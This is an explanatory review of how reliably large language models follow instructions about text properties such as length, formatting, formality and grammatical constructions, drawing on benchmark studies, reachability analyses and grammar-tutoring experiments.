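# Which Instructed Properties of Text Large Language Models Follow Reliably, and Which Resist Control

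## What it means to control a property of generated text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models to write emails, summaries, stories and code, and they usually want to specify more than the subject. They may want an email to stay under 100 words or a story to sound formal. Each such feature is a *property* of the text, and an instruction that a property be present, absent or at a given value is a *constraint*. Models satisfy some constraints almost every time and often miss others, and how complicated a constraint looks to a person does not fully predict whether a model will miss it. To understand why, it helps to know how a model produces text and what counts as controlling it, because people use the word "control" in several senses.

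### How an instruction becomes text

Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gives its size as 30,000 for the Llama family of models and 65,536 for the Falcon family. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of several hundred words takes several hundred runs.

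The software can pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Random drawing can produce a different text each time for the same request, so researchers measure obedience by the *compliance rate*, the share of outputs that satisfy a constraint. The model also writes from left to right and cannot revise earlier tokens. A constraint such as "exactly 50 words" applies to the finished text, but the model chooses only the next word or piece of a word at each step.

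Developers first *pre-train* a model, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, as an exam paper would. Developers then apply *instruction tuning*. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as further training on pairs of instructions and responses, often followed by preference optimisation, which shifts the model towards the answers that raters prefer. Models learn to follow instructions about form largely at this stage, and not all developers use the same data for it.

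A chat model receives its instructions in labelled messages. The *system message*, usually written by the application's developer, sets standing rules, and the *user message* carries the current request. For example, in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the writing task and all the constraints in the system message and only a product description in the user message. Both messages are joined into one token sequence, with special markers at the boundaries, so instructions have no separate channel. When an instruction works, it does so because its tokens shift the probabilities of later tokens. How far it has to shift them depends on the *default probability*, which is how likely the model is to produce the word or property with no constraint.

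Controlling a property also requires a way to decide whether the output complied. For many properties, a small program called a *checker* can do this. To check a word count, for example, it can split the text at the spaces, count the pieces and compare the total with the number requested. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, built a benchmark of 36 constraints that uses only checkers. A checker gives the same result every time, but it tests only what its programmer wrote down, which may not cover everything the instruction requires. One of the 36 constraints asks for a certain number of code blocks. When Vasileva audited the passing answers, 82.4% of the passes on that constraint came from empty blocks.

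Researchers need a person or, more cheaply, another language model to judge whether a memo sounds enthusiastic, because no simple program can. Purpura and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two human experts on 250 responses. Its agreement with the experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. That is decent, but low enough that small differences between high scores for tone or clarity carry little information.

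### Four senses of control

In a hypothetical example, a person asks a model ten times to describe a lighthouse in exactly 50 words. The outputs have 47, 46, 47, 48, 47, 47, 50, 47, 46 and 47 words. With no length instruction, the same model writes about 180 words, and when asked for exactly 100, it writes about 96. Does this person control the length?

*Exact control* means hitting the requested value itself. The model has hardly any exact control over length, since only one output in ten has the requested 50 words. *Directional control* means only that the property moves the right way when the instruction asks for more or less of it. The model does this very well, reliably shortening the text when asked for fewer words and lengthening it when asked for more. That would be enough for most everyday purposes, but it is useless for a form field that rejects anything but 50 words.

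Vasileva scores compliance both as pass or fail and with partial credit for near misses. A 48-word text with a target of 50 words fails but earns about 0.96 in partial credit. For the constraint that no word may occur twice in a text, the average partial-credit score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of the checks passed. A figure for "compliance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

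Suppose the single lighthouse text with 50 words reached that length by ending "very, very, very bright". The worse prose is a *side effect*, a change in a property that nobody asked to change. *Control without side effects* requires the property to have the right value and everything else to stay the same, so the model scores zero out of ten by that standard. Side effects can be far larger. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that models mostly obeyed a ban on commas or on a common word, but that answers under such bans lost 14 to 48% of their comprehensiveness.

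*Reachability* is whether any input makes the model produce the requested value. Suppose our user notices that the texts tend to come out three words short and asks for exactly 53 words, and nine out of ten outputs have 50. Then 50 words was reachable all along, and the poor result was due to the first instruction. When a value is reachable, somebody may find a wording that produces it. Otherwise rewording won't help, and the user needs some means other than the prompt.

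### Recognising a property and producing it

When a model fails to write exactly 50 words, it has often still registered the instruction. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it tasks that used the concept, such as writing an example that met certain conditions or repairing an incomplete haiku. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

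In one well-known example, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then produced words that broke the scheme and, when asked, correctly said that they did not rhyme.

Models were not reliable at recognition either, misjudging whether an example fit a concept around 27% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues report this failure rate as 0.55 because they rescaled it so that 1 corresponds to guessing, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.40 for writing an example. The models they tested are old and varied a good deal, with failure rates on the writing tasks from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. A current model may well manage an ABAB rhyme scheme. Still, defining a property, recognizing it and producing it on request are separate abilities, and a high score on one does not guarantee a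 high score on the others.

Mancoridis and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that correct definitions can create an illusion of understanding. Whether or not they are right, judging text and generating it are tasks with different structures. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), which uses formal language theory, attributes the difficulty of generation to having to produce the right string rather than just any string. A model judging whether two words rhyme already has both words, but a model writing a rhyme between lines one and three has to choose the end of line one before line three exists, then write a third line that makes sense and ends on a rhyming word.

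### Reachability and the GenCtrl experiments

Reachability comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system such as an aircraft on autopilot. Bhargava and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. They define an output as reachable from a given starting text if some prompt, whatever its wording, makes the model produce it. They disregard the trivial solution, in which the person types the output into the sequence in the model's place.

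*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* used search algorithms to look for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely to follow a Wikipedia passage. The search succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the article. With the model Falcon-7b, it succeeded 46% of the time when targets were sampled evenly from the most to the least likely token. Among those successes, a target's original rank had little effect on the prompt length needed, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made a few of the least likely tokens the most likely. An output can therefore be reachable even when its default probability is low.

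The same paper proves that some outputs are unreachable for a single self-attention layer, the component through which tokens exchange information. Part of the layer's output comes from the starting text and may point away from the target. If that part is larger than *kγ*, where *k* is the number of prompt tokens and *γ* depends on the starting text and the layer's weights, no prompt of that length can correct it. The threshold grows in proportion to *k*, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs unreachable, a point that the review *When control meets large language models* (2026) repeats. These conditions differ from ordinary use because the experiments concern one token at a time, and the prompts come from a search procedure that doesn't require them to be readable English.

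Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, put the question in a form closer to practice. Their paper, which came out of Apple in January 2026, asks about properties of whole replies and uses prompts in plain language. It treats a dialogue as a control process. The opening of the conversation is the initial state, each message from the user is an input, and each reply from the model is a new state. A readout function then turns the reply into a measurement, such as its length in characters or a formality score between 0 and 1. The *reachable set* of an opening *x₀* after *t* turns consists of every measurement that some series of inputs from the permitted set *U* produces:

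*R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give the measurement yₜ = y }*

The *controllable set* is the set of values reachable from every opening. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues relax this to 90% of openings and divide continuous scales into bins, with a tolerance of 0.1 on the formality scale.

Nobody can try every prompt, so they sample, and they prove how many samples are enough. The core of the argument is short. Suppose the scale has *N* bins, and consider the bins in which the sampled prompts land with probability at least *p*. One random prompt misses a given bin of this kind with probability at most 1 − *p*, and *m* independent prompts all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*m*. Summed over the bins, the chance of overlooking even one of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. To push that chance below a chosen level *δ*, it suffices to take

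*m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)*

samples, and never fewer than *N*. With ten bins and both *p* and *δ* at 0.05, that makes 104. A second bound of the same type governs the number of openings, and at the settings in the paper it requires at least 57.

The guarantee holds for any model because it does not depend on the model's inner workings. However, it covers only reachability with one family of prompts, which is narrower than the word "reachable" suggests. If a value does not appear in the sample, one can conclude with 95% confidence that prompts of the kind sampled produce it less than 5% of the time, but a quite different prompt might still produce it easily. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds once someone changes the prompts, the openings or the measurement.

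In each of four tasks, a language model has to produce an odd or an even number, a string of one to ten characters, a sentence whose words have a given average length, or a story with a given percentage of formality. After a miss, the user replies with what the model produced and what was requested, for up to five turns. In some runs, the first message also includes five worked examples.

Without examples, none of three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) covered the whole formality scale within five turns. With examples, only Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did. For average word length, also with examples, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. It did better than Gemma3-4B on odd and even numbers, where it was perfect and Gemma3-4B failed to cover both values.

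Feedback helped less than one would hope. In one dialogue, the user requested a formality of 96.31%, and Qwen3-4B's first answer scored 99.72%. The user replied four times that the text was too formal. The next three answers scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and the fifth and final answer was identical to the second.

A model's ability to produce every value of a property can differ greatly from its ability to produce the value requested. SmolLM3-3B produced odd or even numbers as asked with high average accuracy, but still failed the controllability test for that property. The estimate keeps only values that appear from every sampled opening, so a single bad opening can exclude a value. Cheng and colleagues also tested image generators and found the opposite in two of them. These covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation stayed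 below 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues call controllability fragile because the outcome changed with the model, the task, the presence of examples and sometimes an unrelated opening to the conversation, even on tasks simpler than most real ones. The word seems fair for the models they tested, but those were small, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Within the Qwen family, coverage of the formality scale rose steadily with size, but accuracy lagged behind. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random answers.

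### Twenty-one constraints, scored one at a time

Cheng and colleagues looked at a few properties closely. Purpura and colleagues took a wider view, with 21 constraints of the sort a company might impose on its marketing copy. They combined four kinds of text (a promotional email, a product review, an FAQ entry and an internal memo) with eight products, attached between 1 and 20 constraints to each prompt, and ran 4,000 prompts in November 2025. They then computed a compliance rate for each constraint by itself. That is kinder to the models than *joint compliance*, the share of outputs that satisfy all of several constraints at once. Nine of the 21 rows, rounded to two decimals, give the picture:

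| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid contradictions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Use positive language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use the given tone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Keep sentences to 25 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
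| Avoid unsubstantiated superlatives | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Reach a set readability score | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Keep the body to 2–3 paragraphs | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Structure the body into lists using dashes | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

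The problems in the top rows are solved to some extent, but the scoring was lenient. The judge scored tone, positive language and contradictions from 0 to 10, and 5 or higher counted as a pass, although the judge's instructions define 5 as neutral. For sentence length, a checker measured the share of sentences within the limit, and half was enough to pass. A compliance rate near 1.0 also does not show whether the instruction had any effect, because the property may have a high default probability. Promotional emails are cheerful anyway, and a model would presumably write one in positive language without being told to.

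Writing a list with dashes is among the easiest formatting instructions, yet the rates in the bottom row range from 0.07 to 0.99. Size does not explain this, because the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 have rates of 0.97, 0.34 and 0.07. DeepSeek-R1 does not ignore instructions in general either, since it keeps the body short far more often than either Llama model.

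The differences between models on the dash constraint probably don't just reflect some models being better at hard constraints, because the two rows above it don't fit a single scale of difficulty. Qwen3 keeps the body to two or three paragraphs 99% of the time, but keeps those paragraphs to the right length only 62% of the time. Mixtral's rates are 57% and 91%, so neither constraint is harder for every model. A few properties, such as unsubstantiated superlatives, do trouble every model to a similar degree. But for most of the difficult rows, resistance depends on both the property and the model, and a claim about either alone will mislead.

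Some of the gap in the dash row may come from the measurement. The checker passes a text if at least half of its lines begin with a dash. Greetings and headings count against the text, and a model that habitually marks list items with asterisks would fail, though a human reader would see a good list. Other constraints in the same prompt can also conflict with the dash instruction, such as a requirement to wrap the whole answer in JSON, a data format for programs. All seven models faced the same checker and the same conflicts, so these cannot have produced the gap by themselves, but they may well have magnified an ordinary difference in formatting habits.

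Vasileva's benchmark, published in August 2026, supports that reading. It covers 15 mostly newer models and includes a constraint on the exact number of dash items, which is less demanding than turning the whole body into lists. When the prompt contained only one constraint, the models produced the right number of dash items 99% of the time on average, but stated their text's word count correctly only 22% of the time. Differences between models also remained large. Averaged over all constraint types, again with one constraint per prompt, the pass rate was 98.4% for GPT-5.5 and 48.4% for Kimi K2.6.

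The test setup partly explains even that last contrast. The prompts required each model to put its answer between tags, but Kimi K2.6 did so in only 67% of cases. When the tags were missing, the checkers evaluated the entire response, including any stray reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. A low compliance rate can therefore mean that a model cannot produce the property, or that it reached the output limit before finishing its answer.

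## Grammatical structures, common and rare

Grammar is a natural place to look for properties that resist control, because some structures appear in nearly every paragraph, while a reader may not meet others for weeks. Linguists use the word *construction* for a pattern that pairs a form with a meaning, such as the passive ("the window was broken") or the frame "X, let alone Y". One might expect models to produce rarer constructions less reliably on request.

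### The argument from rarity

The reasoning is that models reproduce the frequencies of their training text, so they will rarely produce constructions that are rare in that text, whatever the user asks for.

Many grammatical constructions are rare. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) presents a grammar of 40,688 constructions, of which 48.4% occur only once in the corpus. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning a construction's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The inventory is very fine-grained, so the 48.4% figure doesn't mean that half of English grammar is unusual.

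A construction can be rare in this sense and still have plenty of examples. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that "let alone" appears 4,261 times per billion tokens in the pre-training text of Olmo 3, an open model. If sentences average a little over twenty tokens, that is about one sentence in 10,000. At the same rate, a trillion tokens would contain more than four million examples.

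Models reproduce training frequencies only roughly, since instruction tuning changes the habits they acquire in pre-training. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) lists constructions that occurred at most once in a sample of New York Times articles but more than ten times in model-written samples of similar size. They include pairs of mass nouns like "sand and gravel" and one-word fragments like "But!". This is weak evidence of a departure from training frequencies, since the authors acknowledge that chance may explain the absence from the newspaper sample, and the New York Times is not the training set.

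*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for doubt. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and earlier experiments showed that they treat invented adjectives of the same type the same way. They have noticed that such adjectives never come before a noun. Even the largest models that Bonial and colleagues tested did not make this inference for invented words. The models did, however, understand familiar constructions containing unfamiliar words. They evidently extend patterns to combinations missing from the training text, which a system that merely replayed frequencies would not do.

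The main weakness is in the last step, which relies on the frequency of "let alone" across all text, one sentence in 10,000. The relevant figure is the probability of the construction given the instruction that precedes it. In a grammar book, the words "Here is a sentence with 'let alone'" are almost always followed by such a sentence, so a model that reproduced its training frequencies perfectly would comply with the instruction.

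The base rate does not drop out entirely, though. If *C* stands for the construction and *I* for the instruction, Bayes' rule gives

*odds(C | I) = odds(C) × P(I | C) / P(I | not C)*

The fraction measures how much more often the instruction comes before text with the construction than before text without it. Without an instruction, the odds of "let alone" appearing are 1 to 9,999. If an explicit request has a fraction of one million, the odds rise to about 100 to 1, and the model complies 99% of the time. If a vaguer request has a fraction of only 1,000, the model complies 9% of the time. With the same vague request, a construction that already appears in one sentence in ten would still reach 99%.

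The numbers are invented, and instruction-tuned models do not choose constructions by frequency alone, but the calculation supports a narrower version of the argument, that a rare construction needs a more informative instruction than a common one. Rarity should make the model less reliable when the instruction is an obscure label or a loose description, but matter little when the request is explicit or includes examples.

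### Learner grammar on request

Much of the best evidence on requested grammatical constructions comes from language teaching. The English Grammar Profile (O'Keeffe and Mark, 2017) lists 1,222 grammar skills and the level at which learners typically master each, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. Skill 1082, at level A2, is using "enjoy" with a verb in *-ing*. "I enjoy swimming" uses this construction, "I enjoy music" does not, and "I enjoy to swim" is the mistake that a teacher wants to prevent. A chatbot that practises this skill with a learner should keep using the construction in its own replies.

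Ribeiro-Flucht, Chen and Meurers (2025), in *A Framework for Proficiency-Aligned Grammar Practice in LLM-Based Dialogue Systems*, had five models act as the tutor in such conversations. GPT-4o played the learner and was sometimes difficult, making grammatical mistakes, asking what something meant or answering "I don't know". In 25 of the tasks, the tutor was supposed to use a given construction in each of its turns. These tasks covered five constructions:

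- "enjoy" with a verb in *-ing*
- the simple past ("we ate pizza")
- the simple present with an adverb of frequency ("I usually wake up at six")
- an adverb of degree before an adjective ("really important")
- "it" as an empty subject ("it is cold here")

The basic prompt gave the tutor a topic, such as enjoyable hobbies, and asked for short, simple sentences, but did not mention the construction. The detailed prompt named the construction, gave examples and suggested questions, such as "What do you enjoy doing?" An automatic grammar annotator then checked every turn. Such annotators make mistakes, so it helps that McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, later used a language model to score the same conversations.

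| Tutor model | Construction not mentioned | Construction named, with examples | Same texts, scored by McCurdy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 28.0% | 69.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.2% | 87.8% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 80.5% | 75.0% |

The first column of percentages is roughly a default probability rather than a measure of compliance, because it was recorded without any instruction. The probability is high because a conversation about enjoyable hobbies easily leads to "enjoy" with a verb in *-ing*. The instruction and its examples raise it by about 40 to 55 points.

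These constructions are among the most common in English, so rarity can't explain why the models still missed them 9 to 31% of the time by the original scoring. Part of the reason may be that the tutor had to keep using the construction for a whole conversation. When a student asks "What does that mean?", answering matters more than using the construction again by mentioning another hobby. When McCurdy and colleagues repeated the task with single turns and slightly different prompts, Llama 3.1 8B came close to a perfect score with the detailed prompt alone.

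Human raters also scored the tutors' replies for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. With the detailed prompt, the average for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 4.9 to 4.3. GPT-4o stayed at 4.5 but used the constructions less often. This may have kept the conversation natural while weakening the grammar exercise, though the averages alone can't establish that.

Ribeiro-Flucht and colleagues also had the annotator check each turn, and the model rewrote any turn that lacked the target construction. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 91.4% to 96.3% by the annotator's scoring, but only from 84.8% to 85.8% by the later scoring. Because the same annotator triggered the rewrites and scored them, the larger gain probably includes turns that it accepted but that didn't contain the construction.

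Dominik Glandorf and colleagues set a harder task in 2025, which McCurdy and colleagues also repeated. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue a natural conversation after four turns, using one to six constructions from a set of 29 that involved negation, superlatives and "would". Glandorf's best method combined further training with a program that steered the choice of tokens. Its success rate was 87% with one target and 50% with six. When McCurdy and colleagues rescored the texts, plain prompting scored 71% with one target and 42% with six. The scoring treats each requested construction separately, so the share of replies containing all six was presumably far lower.

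One test case shows why the rate falls. Two people are discussing the film *The Shape of Water*, and one asks who directed it. The reply must contain a negative question, a superlative inside a longer noun phrase ("the best film of the year") and "would" to express a wish. Each is everyday English, but hardly any natural answer to that question contains all three. The conversation changes the probability of a construction, just as the instruction does, and here it makes the required constructions less likely.

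McCurdy and colleagues report that frontier models can usually produce the constructions when asked. Their study mainly aimed to improve much smaller models by steering them during generation, but it also included the widest test of plain prompting so far. They gave GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's flagship, one attempt at each of 1,218 skills from the English Grammar Profile. It produced the target 95.4% of the time at the lowest level, A1, and 95.8% at the highest, C2. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 84.1% at A1 to 73.8% at C2.

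The decline seen in the weaker model had therefore disappeared in the stronger one. Small differences near the top are not meaningful, though, because in another of the experiments the judge and a second model disagreed on 5.5% of the texts. Some skills also cannot be verified from one sentence. For example, a single reply cannot show the difference between a "limited range" of superlative phrases and an "increasing range", which the profile distinguishes.

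This result is at best a suggestive test of the rarity argument, because a level in the English Grammar Profile records when learners master a skill, which depends only partly on frequency. Connecting clauses with "plus" is a B1 skill, two levels above connecting them with "but", yet any newspaper contains both. The result does show that a model can easily produce, on request, grammar that takes people years to learn.

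### Exact numbers and the shape of a sentence

Results look much worse when the instruction specifies an amount. Miaschi, Dell'Orletta and Venturi (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models via Linguistic Profiling*, asked models for sentences with given values of 20 grammatical properties. Some were counts of a word class, as in "Generate a sentence with 2 verbs". Others described the sentence's structure.

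In a *dependency analysis*, every word except one attaches to another word, called its head. In the sentence "The man who sold the boat left," the main verb, "left", has no head. "Man" attaches to "left" as its subject, "sold" attaches to "man" as the verb of the clause describing him, "boat" attaches to "sold" as its object, and the second "the" attaches to "boat". The longest path down from "left" ends at that "the" and has four links, so the *tree depth* is four. The *longest dependency link* connects "man" and "left", the second and seventh words, which are five positions apart.

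The two measures can vary separately. Adding "to my sister" gives "The man who sold the boat to my sister left," which increases the longest link from five to eight but leaves the depth at four. Anyone who speaks English can write such sentences, but almost nobody could write one with a longest link of exactly eight without working it out on paper.

Miaschi and colleagues took five increasing values of each property from a collection of 19,282 real sentences. They had five models (Gemma 2B and 7B, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B) each write 50 sentences per value, or 250 per property. They measured exact control as the share of sentences with the requested value. They measured directional control with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the produced values rise in step with the requested ones and 0 when there is no such tendency. The table gives results for the best and worst models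 when the prompt contained no examples.

| Property | Mistral 7B, exact | Mistral 7B, correlation | Gemma 2B, exact | Gemma 2B, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 74.0% | 0.95 | 28.8% | not significant |
| Prepositions | 64.4% | 0.96 | 23.6% | 0.55 |
| Verbs | 57.6% | 0.76 | 25.2% | 0.56 |
| Nouns | 12.4% | 0.93 | 8.8% | 0.63 |
| Tree depth | 29.2% | 0.76 | 13.6% | not significant |
| Longest dependency link | 3.6% | 0.75 | 9.2% | not significant |

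A model that ignored the requested number and gave every sentence the same value would score 20% if that value was one of the five requested. Gemma 2B averaged 22.5% on the word classes and 19.1% on the properties of sentence structure, so its exact scores are hardly evidence of control. Mistral matched the requested length of the longest link only 3.6% of the time, but its links did grow longer when longer ones were requested, with a correlation of 0.75. Nouns are an even clearer case of good directional control with poor exact control.

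Models generally did best when the requested value was zero and worst at the highest value. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that high values are harder because they may be less frequent in English. Some certainly are, since the collection had no more than five sentences for them. But high values also require more counting than zero, which requires none, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rarity or counting caused the difficulty.

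Leaving a structure out can also be hard, and all five models struggled to write a sentence without nouns. *Controllable Text Generation To Evaluate Linguistic Abilities of Italian LLMs* (Ciaccio, Dell'Orletta and colleagues), a parallel study of Italian, tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that they too did better when asked for none of a structure than for a high number. The exception was subjects, where the models did better with one than with none. Rarity does not easily explain this exception, because Italian speakers routinely leave out subject pronouns ("dormo" is a complete sentence meaning "I'm sleeping"). It may arise because several of the models are adapted from Llama and Mistral, which learned mostly from English.

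The English results changed a lot, though not always for the better, when the prompt included five example sentences with the requested value. Gemma 7B's success rate rose from 7.2% to 47.2% for the longest dependency link, and Gemma 2B's rose from 13.6% to 52.0% for tree depth. Mistral's average on the word classes fell from 44.6% to 39.8%. Success at the highest values improved slightly overall, which fits the idea that an informative instruction matters most for unusual requests. The gains also show that the models could reach some of the values they had missed without examples.

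Ciaccio and colleagues then asked each model how many verbs, nouns or words its own sentences contained. The best model, ANITA, counted the verbs correctly 32% of the time, although it had written the requested number 46% of the time. It counted the words in a sentence correctly 7% of the time and wrote the requested length 25% of the time. ANITA may have learned what a sentence with two verbs looks like without being able to count the verbs in one. The other five models were better at counting than at writing the requested number. Cerbero, for example, counted correctly 38% of the time and wrote the requested number 21% of the time, averaged over all properties.

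These models are old and small, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with current ones. A frontier model of late 2026 would very likely do far better when asked for three verbs. It is harder to guess whether it could write a sentence whose longest dependency link has a given length, because people hardly ever describe sentences that way and the training text must contain few such requests.

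### Including, counting and matching

Llama 3.1 8B used a named construction in 78% of its turns, and Mistral 7B wrote the requested number of verbs in 58% of its sentences. The models are similar in size, and verbs are at least as familiar as "enjoy" with a verb in *-ing*. The comparison is only rough because the tests differ in other ways, but there is good reason to expect a gap, because the tasks grouped under "grammatical control" leave the model very different amounts of freedom.

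A request to include a construction gives the model the most freedom. The model can use "enjoy swimming" in the first sentence or the last, and nothing it writes afterwards can undo this. If the conversation changes topic, there will usually be another opportunity. A request for an exact count, such as "exactly three verbs", also requires the model to avoid a fourth. A sentence that meets the constraint after eight words may violate it after ten, and the model can't go back to delete the extra verb. Requests for a specific tree depth or longest dependency link are similar, with the added difficulty that a single word at the end can change the value.

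A text that must match a whole parse tree can vary only in its words. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) gives an example template that requires the word "there" as an empty subject, then a present-tense verb, an adverb, a determiner and a singular noun, grouped in a specified way. "There is always a chance" and "There is never a reason" both fit. "There is always hope" does not, because it lacks the determiner, although most readers would call its grammar the same. The paper's method steers a model towards the template during generation, and is covered in the section on means other than the prompt.

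The template also shows how much depends on the form of the instruction. Miaschi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of paraphrasing in which ChatGPT imitated the structure of a sample sentence well but struggled when the prompt contained the parse itself. The requested grammar was comparable in both cases, but a sentence is a much more familiar way to convey it than a string of nested brackets and labels, and a model can predict what should follow more easily when the instruction is familiar.

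A very common kind of sentence, such as "There is always a chance", can be hard to obtain if the user specifies it as a syntax tree, while a rare construction may be easy to obtain if the user only wants it somewhere in the text. A comparison of compliance rates for common and rare structures should therefore use the same type of request for both. Otherwise, it will mostly measure the difference between including a structure, counting it and matching it.

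### Constructions that really are rare

No published study appears to request common and rare constructions in the same way and measure how often the model produces each. There is a good deal of work on whether models know rare constructions, and a few experiments partly address the question.

Lack of grammatical knowledge seems to be the smaller problem. A *parasitic gap* is a missing object that is possible only because another phrase in the sentence is also missing its object, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" People understand such sentences but seldom write them. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4, a model from 2023, judged English sentences of this type almost perfectly.

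Models learn meaning later. Scivetti and colleagues studied "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", all of which can link two items on a scale. A reader of "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" concludes that the tiny rock is easier to lift. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the continuation "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and to the same sentence with "harder". They then replaced "let alone" with "or" to control for what the model had learned about rocks. If the model understands the construction, it should favour the correct continuation more strongly with "let alone" than with "or".

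Even very small models among the 36 did well on tests of form, but nearly all those with fewer than roughly 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on tests of meaning. The Pythia model with 12 billion parameters learned both, but it learned form much earlier in training. Of the four constructions, it first learned the meaning of "let alone", which is the most frequent and least ambiguous. Scivetti and colleagues do not claim that frequency is the cause.

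Compliance tests can miss this gap between form and meaning. A checker that searches for the words "let alone" would pass "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which has the two rocks in the wrong order. A model could score 100% on such a test with sentences that make no sense. Current frontier models are far larger than the models that had trouble with the meaning in these experiments, but small models that run on a phone may not be.

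*FreqBLiMP* (2026) directly varies the frequency of words, not of grammatical structures. It tests whether models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the same structure appears with common and with increasingly rare words. On one test of the passive, the average accuracy of six models fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. Judging such a sentence requires knowing whether the verb allows a passive ("the guest was insulted" is fine and "the guest was smiled" is not), and a model has less to go on when the verb is rare. The researchers do not conclude that the models lose their grasp of the passive. When they compared the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences instead of asking for a yes or no, accuracy on some structures did not fall.

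If the effect carries over to writing, a model can mostly avoid it by choosing its own words. When asked for a passive, it can use a verb such as "insulted". Problems would arise if the user also specified the words, for example by asking for a passive with an obscure technical verb.

Models have produced rare structures in a few scattered cases. In a *centre-embedded* sentence, one clause interrupts another, as in "The mouse that the cat chased escaped", and with a second interruption ("The mouse that the cat that the dog bit chased escaped") most people lose track. *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), whose later version includes OpenAI's reasoning model o1, describes such sentences as exceedingly rare and probably sparse in the training data. The model o1 constructed some without being explicitly asked to. This shows that a model can produce a rare structure, but it doesn't measure how often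 models comply when asked for one.

*BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) comes closer to an ordinary request. It prompted a language model for 400 sentences, each containing a given phrase like "day by day" or "face to face", and one author rated how acceptable each sentence was. The sentences were meant for testing other models, not for measuring control. Still, the researchers needed hundreds of examples of an uncommon construction and got them by asking a language model, for less than five dollars.

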